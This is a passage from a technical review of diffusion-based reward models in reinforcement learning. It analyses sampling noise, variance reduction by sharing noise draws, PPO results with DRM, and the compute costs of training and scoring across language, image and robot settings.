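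| RMB pairs | 78.0 | 77.97 ± 0.07 | 78.26 ± 0.04 |
| RM-Bench | 68.8 | 68.92 ± 0.16 | 68.06 ± 0.09 |
| JudgeBench | 58.6 | 57.85 ± 0.57 | 57.16 ± 0.37 |

DRM-Multi's main RewardBench v2 score comes from a slightly lucky run, as it lies just above the 95% confidence interval for the mean (64.8 to 65.5). The main score for PPE votes is about three standard deviations above its mean, which is hard to explain by chance, so something else about that run may have differed.

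Individual rewards can be noisy even when a benchmark score has a small standard deviation across seeds. A benchmark averages thousands of decisions, so random errors on single answers largely cancel. DRM-Multi could score close to 56.5% on every seed with one draw per answer and still give the policy very noisy rewards. Comparing one draw with 32 is therefore better evidence about the noise than comparing seeds.

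### DRM as the reward for PPO

Wang and colleagues then used DRM-Multi's rewards to train a chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Nahim and colleagues explain that PPO limits how far one update can change the policy. Unlike GRPO, PPO takes its baseline from a separate value network.

The starting model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. Training made one pass through 62,880 prompts in 131 batches of 480. Separate runs used FsfairX and ArmoRM as the reward model, with the same setup. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting chatbots on two benchmarks:

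| Reward model | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| DRM-Multi | 2.0 | 74.8 |

DRM-Multi produced the best chatbot on both, but the gain can't come from using the shape of its reward distribution. Wang and colleagues averaged the reward over 32 draws and 19 attributes as usual, so PPO received one number per answer, as it did from the scalar models. Averaging 15,360 draws across a batch of 480 answers would leave little sampling noise in the update.

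The gain over FsfairX is also small, and Wang and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars. Li and colleagues give an idea of the uncertainty on Arena-Hard v2. Their starting model, scored by a different judge, got 6.4% on the benchmark's hard prompts, with an error range of roughly one point either way. The range should be narrower for scores of 1 or 2, perhaps half a point, but half a point is still large compared with a gap of 0.7, and it doesn't include the variation between training runs.

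The experiment shows that PPO can learn from an averaged diffusion reward without obvious trouble. Wang and colleagues do not report a test of how much sampling noise matters, which would require training with the same reward model at one draw and at 32, with several seeds for each.

### Spread between answers

A policy learns only if the reward model gives different answers different scores, so some variation in rewards is necessary. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "reward variance" to mean the variance of the rewards across a policy's answers to the same prompt, and distinguish it from the variance of the gradient estimate. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. An eightfold drop in reward variance therefore doubles this lower bound.

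In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, and they ran each setting three times. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a reward variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, and an average of reward variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

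Those reward models were deterministic, so all their variance came from differences between answers. With a sampled reward, the measured variance has two parts:

Var(score) = Var(mean score of each answer) + E( s² )

Only the first part of the variance gives the policy something to learn. In the GRPO example it is 1, but single draws have a total variance of 5, so a developer who measured the total would greatly overestimate how well the reward model separates answers. To estimate the first part, the developer could score every answer twice with fresh draws and take the covariance between the two sets of scores, since their errors are independent. Here the covariance would be 1 and the correlation 0.2. If each score were an average of 32 draws, the correlation would be 0.89.

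### Random noise levels in denoising-error rewards

In rewards based on denoising error, the noise comes instead from the random noise levels and noise samples used to estimate the error. For each distance in FM-IRL, Wan and colleagues take 100 draws with noise levels spread evenly across the range, with a small random shift, so that no estimate relies mainly on very noisy or nearly clean versions of the step.

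FM-IRL's reward is the difference between two distances, so errors in the estimates average out and the first derivation applies. Wan and colleagues describe their faster one-draw version as unbiased. That is true of the distance, but the discriminator's training loss is a nonlinear function of the distances, so noise can change the average loss as well as its variance. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on this bias for preference training of diffusion language models. The bias comes from the same convexity that makes DRM's pairwise loss favour narrow distributions.

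### Using the same draws for both denoisers

When a reward subtracts one denoising error from another, using the same random draws for both reduces the noise at no extra cost. For two estimates a and b,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 · Cov(a, b)

Separate draws make the covariance zero. With shared draws, a noise sample that is hard for one denoiser is usually hard for the other too, so the covariance is positive and much of the error cancels.

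Using the same noise ε for both denoisers can make the reward less noisy, as the walking robots from the section on comparing denoisers show. At ᾱ = 0.5, an expert-speed denoiser has a squared error of 0.25 · ε² on a robot moving at exactly the experts' average speed. If ordinary robots are slower by δ on average, their denoiser's squared error on the same robot is 0.25 · (ε − δ)². Subtracting the first error from the second cancels the ε² terms and leaves 0.25 · δ² − 0.5 · δ · ε.

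| Gap δ between average speeds | Mean difference in error | Variance, separate draws | Variance, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 |

Sharing draws halves the variance when the two groups are far apart and cuts it by a factor of 101 when they are close. In the second case, reducing the standard deviation to the size of the signal takes about 400 shared draws or 40,400 separate ones. Sharing is most useful in imitation learning, because the learner becomes harder to distinguish from the expert as it improves.

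*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) classifies images by comparing denoising errors under different labels, using the same noise draws for each label. With separate draws, even thousands of samples were too few to distinguish the classes reliably. The paper compares sharing the draws to a paired test in statistics, which measures differences within matched pairs.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in LLaDA, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. They tuned it on 350,000 preference pairs with DPO, using random noise levels and masks to estimate likelihoods under the tuned and original models. The table gives the variance of the resulting preference score and of the training gradient, along with accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and the score on Arena-Hard:

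| Draws | Shared between models | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

The score's variance was about a thousand times higher with separate draws than with shared ones, but the gradient's variance was only about four times higher. The slope of the DPO loss is bounded, so a very wrong score can't produce an unlimited update. Benchmark scores changed even less, and Arena-Hard was better with separate draws. More draws raised both benchmark scores, which suggests that less noise helps, although the table has only one result per setting.

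Four draws at four different noise levels gave a score variance of 2.2, while four draws at a single level gave 7.3. This supports Wan and colleagues' decision to spread their draws across noise levels. Two later methods for diffusion language models also share draws between the policy and the reference model (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025; *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, 2025).

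Sharing starting noise might also help a model that generates rewards. Suppose the rewards for answers A and B follow bell curves with means of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. With separate starting noise, the difference between two sampled rewards has a standard deviation of 2.83. With the same starting noise and an exact deterministic sampler, the difference would always be 1. The benefit would be smaller if the two distributions had different shapes, and DRM's ten strongly guided steps are far from exact. Wang and colleagues report no test of shared starting noise, which would only require reusing one set of draws for all the answers to a prompt.

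### What averaging removes

Averaging sampled rewards reduces the sampling noise but also discards information about how much raters disagree. If raters split evenly between 0 and 4 on an answer, the average of 32 draws from even a perfect reward model usually falls between 1.3 and 2.7. That is accurate enough for maximising expected reward, but a regressor trained on the same ratings estimates the mean directly, without sampling noise.

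Disagreement can affect the policy only if the reward is some other summary of the draws. One option is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues tried for ranking answers but not for PPO. Another is a low quantile. The 25% quantile is 0 for the split answer and 1.5 for an answer that everyone scores 1.5, so the policy would learn to prefer the second.

These summaries still need several draws per answer, and they are biased if there are too few. If a developer takes the lowest of four draws as the 25% quantile, the split answer gets a 4 instead of a 0 one time in sixteen, so its average is 0.25. With the eighth-lowest of 32 draws, this happens about one time in a thousand.

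Drawing more samples can't correct errors in the distribution. DRM-Multi often produces several peaks where raters nearly agree, so a policy trained on its low quantiles would also learn to avoid some answers that hardly anyone dislikes.

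## What training and scoring cost

Diffusion reward models don't necessarily take much compute to train. DRM's two heads took 1.11 and 0.43 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), though preparing their inputs may well have taken longer. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that training can take a lot of compute, but they don't separate the compute used to train the generative model from that used to prepare its inputs or to score behaviour during reinforcement learning.

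The compute needed depends largely on what the system adds noise to. DRM adds noise to the reward, which has at most 19 numbers, so a small network can denoise it while a large one processes the answer only once. Systems that add noise to an image or a video frame have to run their main network on every noisy version.

### Training DRM's heads

In each training update, the diffusion model makes one prediction per example, at one random noise level, so the update takes about as much compute as it would for a regressor of the same size. The diffusion model may need more passes through the data, because each pass covers only one noise level per example.

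DRM's head is also small, with 12 million parameters, or 0.16% of the full model. The rest are in the frozen encoder. Wang and colleagues trained DRM-Multi's head in 1.11 GPU-hours and DRM-Pref's in 0.43, both on A800 GPUs. These times include a validation run after every epoch.

These figures leave out the encoder, which has to read every training answer once. On a sample of 256 answers, it took 36.7 milliseconds (ms) per answer. At that speed, DRM-Multi's training set would take

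569,000 × 0.0367 s ≈ 20,900 s ≈ 5.8 hours

which is five times as long as training the head. DRM-Pref's 273,000 pairs contain 546,000 answers, so its encoder pass would take 5.6 hours, or 13 times as long as training its head. These are probably overestimates, because the measurement used a batch size of 1 and a GPU usually works faster on larger batches. The stored encodings take up about 17 kilobytes each, or roughly 10 gigabytes for DRM-Multi's whole training set.

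Freezing the encoder saves the most compute when a developer trains many versions of the head. Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates, three dropout rates and three batch sizes, for up to 45 combinations. At 1.1 GPU-hours each, training all 45 would take about 50 GPU-hours, plus a single encoder pass that they all share. If the encoder were trained too, every combination would need at least one training pass through the data. Each pass would take about 17 hours, because a training update takes roughly three times as long as a forward pass.

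DRM saves compute because its encoder, FsfairX, is frozen. A regression head trained on the same stored encodings would need no more compute than DRM, so the saving doesn't come from diffusion. DRM also relies on the earlier training of FsfairX.

### Scoring an answer with DRM

Wang and colleagues timed DRM against FsfairX and the quantile model QRM, scoring one answer at a time. The total includes overheads such as moving data, so it is slightly more than the sum of the encoder and head times:

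| Reward model | Draws | Denoising steps | Encoder (ms) | Diffusion head (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (scalar) | – | – | 39.0 | – | 39.0 |
| QRM (quantile) | – | – | 48.1 | – | 48.1 |
| DRM | 1 | 10 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 62.4 |
| DRM, default | 32 | 10 | 38.8 | 22.5 | 63.6 |
| DRM | 32 | 5 | 41.2 | 11.1 | 53.8 |

By default, DRM takes 1.63 times as long as FsfairX. It uses only 0.05 gigabytes more memory at its peak, on top of 14.1.

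Going from 1 draw to 32 adds about 1 ms, because the GPU processes the draws in parallel. Each denoising step starts from the previous result, so the steps have to run in order, and halving their number halves the head's time. This made the head 11.4 ms faster, but the total fell by only 9.8 ms, mainly because the same encoder happened to run 2.4 ms slower in the five-step test.

Using five steps lowers DRM-Multi's average accuracy over the six benchmark columns from 66.2% to 65.9%, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. DRM-Pref's average falls further, from 65.8% to 64.9%, and its largest drop is 1.7 points, on PPE's checkable tasks. Using five steps therefore seems worthwhile for DRM-Multi, but less so for DRM-Pref.

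The head's 22 ms is surprisingly long for how little arithmetic it does. Guidance requires two predictions, one with the condition and one without, so ten steps and 32 draws take 640 evaluations of the head. The head has 12 million parameters, so these evaluations take about 7.7 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the encoder does for one token of text. For a prompt and answer totaling 500 tokens, the head does about 0.2% as much arithmetic as the encoder. Most of its 22 ms is probably the fixed overhead of running many tiny operations one after another. A larger batch would spread that overhead over many answers, so the slowdown in actual training may be well below 1.63.

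### Image reward models

For images, the large network is the one that processes the noisy input. DiNa-LRM and the step-wise image reward model each use a generator with about 2 billion parameters, and each was trained for one pass through its data. Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM's head and adapters on 0.8 million pairs with 8 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues trained all the remaining weights of the step-wise model on 1.4 million pairs with 64 GPUs, each handling only two pairs at a time. One hour on those 64 GPUs is nearly 60 times the total GPU time that DRM-Multi's head needed.

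Scoring an image takes less compute than generating one, because both models add noise to the image once and read the features in a single pass. One pass is usually enough for DiNa-LRM. When Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each, with new noise each time, an average of 2.3% of the decisions differed from the majority decision for that pair. At a noise level of 0.8, the figure was 6.3%.

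A deeper network seems a better use of extra computation than more noise levels. Using three noise levels instead of one tripled the generator's computation and raised DiNa-LRM's average accuracy by 1.0 point. Using 20 of the generator's blocks instead of 12 took about 1.7 times as much computation and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while using only 8 lowered it by 3.4 points.

### Video and robot reward models

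Diffusion Reward generates a video frame for every reward, which takes ten denoising steps through a network with 16 transformer blocks. On the Adroit door task with one A40 GPU, Huang and colleagues measured a speed of 86.4 frames per second (11.6 ms per frame) with one generated frame per reward and 45.9 frames per second (21.8 ms per frame) with four. Each extra generated frame therefore adds about 3.4 ms.

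If these speeds cover the whole training loop, and the first generated frame takes as long as the others, the loop would take about 8.2 ms per frame without the diffusion model. The reward model would then slow training by a factor of about 1.4. Over the 3 million steps allowed for an Adroit task, that would add nearly three hours to a run that would otherwise take just under seven.

Generating more frames per reward brought no clear benefit here. Learning changed little with one to three frames, and with four it stalled partway before recovering. Removing all randomness from sampling also made learning worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a noisy reward encourages exploration, though they tested this on only two tasks with three seeds each.

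The rewards for single robot steps come from much smaller networks. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and FM-IRL both use four hidden layers of 128 units, with 3 × 128 × 128, or about 49,000, parameters connecting those layers. DPR measures the denoising error at each of its ten noise levels, so each reward takes ten passes through the network. C-DPR repeats these passes under a second label, for a total of 20. Scoring a million recorded steps with DPR would take about as much arithmetic as DRM's encoder needs to read 70 tokens of text.

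FM-IRL needs 200 passes per reward, 100 for each label. Together they still take less arithmetic than a single evaluation of DRM's head, and all 200 can run at once. Computing the penalty on the student's actions may well take longer, because the flow-matching teacher has to generate state-action pairs, and the paper's settings specify 100 steps for generation. Wan and colleagues describe the penalty's computational overhead as minimal but report no separate timing.

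Wan and colleagues describe DRAIL as estimating each error from one random draw, so its discriminator needs two passes per reward, far fewer than FM-IRL's 200. They argue that FM-IRL's discriminator is more efficient because flow matching needs fewer steps to generate good samples, but neither discriminator generates samples when it scores a step.

The table brings these figures together. A pass is one evaluation of the network that processes the noisy input.

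| System | Parameters | Training the reward model | Passes per reward | Effect on the reinforcement learning loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM-Multi | 12 million, plus a frozen 7.5 billion | 1.11 GPU-hours, plus the encoder pass | 640 (32 draws, 10 steps, with and without condition) | not reported |
| Diffusion Reward | not reported | GPU-hours not reported | 10, in order | about 1.4 times slower (estimate) |
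| FM-IRL | about 50,000 (estimate) | happens during reinforcement learning; GPU-hours not reported | 200, in parallel | slowdown from the reward not reported |
| DPR | about 50,000 (estimate) | GPU-hours not reported | 10, or 20 for C-DPR, in parallel | almost none if the rewards are stored first |
| DiNa-LRM | about 2 billion, mostly frozen | one pass through 0.8 million pairs on 8 GPUs | 1, or 3 with three noise levels | 71% less reward computation than HPSv3 |
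| Step-wise image reward model | about 2 billion | one pass through 1.4 million pairs on 64 GPUs | 1 per image scored | 2.5 times fewer training steps than standard GRPO for the same reward |

Compute depends on the size of each pass as well as the number of passes. DRM has the most passes in the table, but each is tiny, whereas DiNa-LRM's single pass goes through a large image generator.

### How much slower reinforcement learning becomes

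Slow scoring matters less when the rest of the training loop is slow too. If everything else takes g seconds per item, replacing a scorer that takes c seconds with one that takes c′ seconds slows the loop by a factor of

(g + c′) / (g + c)

If writing an answer and updating the language model take one second of GPU time in total, replacing FsfairX with DRM raises the time per answer from 1.039 to 1.064 seconds, a slowdown of about 2%. Diffusion Reward adds about 3.4 ms per frame, compared with DRM's extra 25 ms per answer, but it slows training more because the rest of simulated robot training takes so little time per frame.

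In Wang and colleagues' PPO experiment, the policy generated 62,880 answers. At the speeds measured for single answers, scoring them with DRM instead of FsfairX would add about 26 minutes of GPU time. Generating the answers and updating all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter policy would normally take far longer. The 26 minutes is only an estimate, because the paper gives no timing for the whole run.

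A reward model adds no computation when the finished policy runs. FM-IRL takes advantage of this by using an ordinary small network as the student. In its maze experiment, the student chose actions much faster than three policies that had to run a flow-matching model for every action.

### Fewer steps and distillation

Using fewer denoising steps is the simplest way to speed up a reward model that generates samples. The number of steps can't be cut too far, because a single step from pure noise gives almost exactly the mean.

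Distillation can avoid this problem by training a new network to copy the result of the whole sampling process. A consistency model, for example, is trained to return the clean value at the end of a denoising path from any point on that path. In the earlier example of raters split between −1 and +1, an ordinary denoiser given a noise value of 0.5 returns about 0.003. The DDIM path from 0.5 ends at +1, so an ideal consistency model returns +1 in one step.

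The ideal output jumps from −1 to +1 as the starting noise passes zero. A real network would smooth that jump, so some samples would land between the peaks. The distilled model would therefore need to be checked against human ratings again, even if its average scores stayed the same.

Distilling DRM's sampler into one step might cut sampling time from 22 ms to about 2 ms, which would bring the total to about 43 ms, close to FsfairX's 39 ms. The distilled network should copy DRM's usual ten-step sampler, because running the original with 50 steps made its rankings much worse. Wang and colleagues report no experiments with distillation.

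A developer who needs only the average reward, which is all PPO used, could train a regression head to predict the average of DRM's 32 draws. Scoring would then take about as long as with FsfairX, but it would no longer produce a distribution of rewards.

This kind of distillation wouldn't speed up scoring a step in DPR or FM-IRL, since they have no denoising path to shorten. They can save computation by using fewer noise draws or noise levels, which is why Pang and colleagues chose 10 levels over 20.

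### Latent spaces

Compression reduces the compute needed for every pass, both in Diffusion Reward and in the image reward models, but training the compressor also takes compute. Huang and colleagues trained theirs for 200 passes through the expert videos before training the diffusion model for another 100. Image reward models avoid this step by using an existing compressor. However, each latent space needs its own reward model, so supporting several families of generators multiplies the training compute. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a separate version of DiNa-LRM for Stable Diffusion XL.

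### When stored encodings stop helping

Stored encodings save time when a model scores the same behaviour repeatedly. When a developer tests a new guidance scale on a fixed set of answers, DRM's head can use the stored encodings and take about 22 ms per answer instead of 64 ms. The advantage over a scalar model disappears, though, because a scalar head would need almost no time to score the same encodings. DPR benefits even more from storage because its recordings and reward model don't change while the policy learns, so it can score each recorded step once and save the result.

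In PPO, the policy generates a new answer each time, so DRM must run its full 7.5-billion-parameter encoder on every answer it scores. Storing the encodings would not help, because the policy will have changed by the time the same prompt comes up again and will probably generate a different answer. If the policy generates several answers to each prompt, as in GRPO, the developer can reuse the encoder's internal states for the prompt across those answers. These states are the same whichever answer follows, because the encoder processes text from left to right.

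Storing computed features is also less useful for image reward models, even when the generator is frozen and the set of images is fixed. DRM adds noise after the encoder, so one stored encoding works for every noise level and noise sample. DiNa-LRM adds noise before the generator, so changing the noise level or sample changes all the features and requires another pass through the network.
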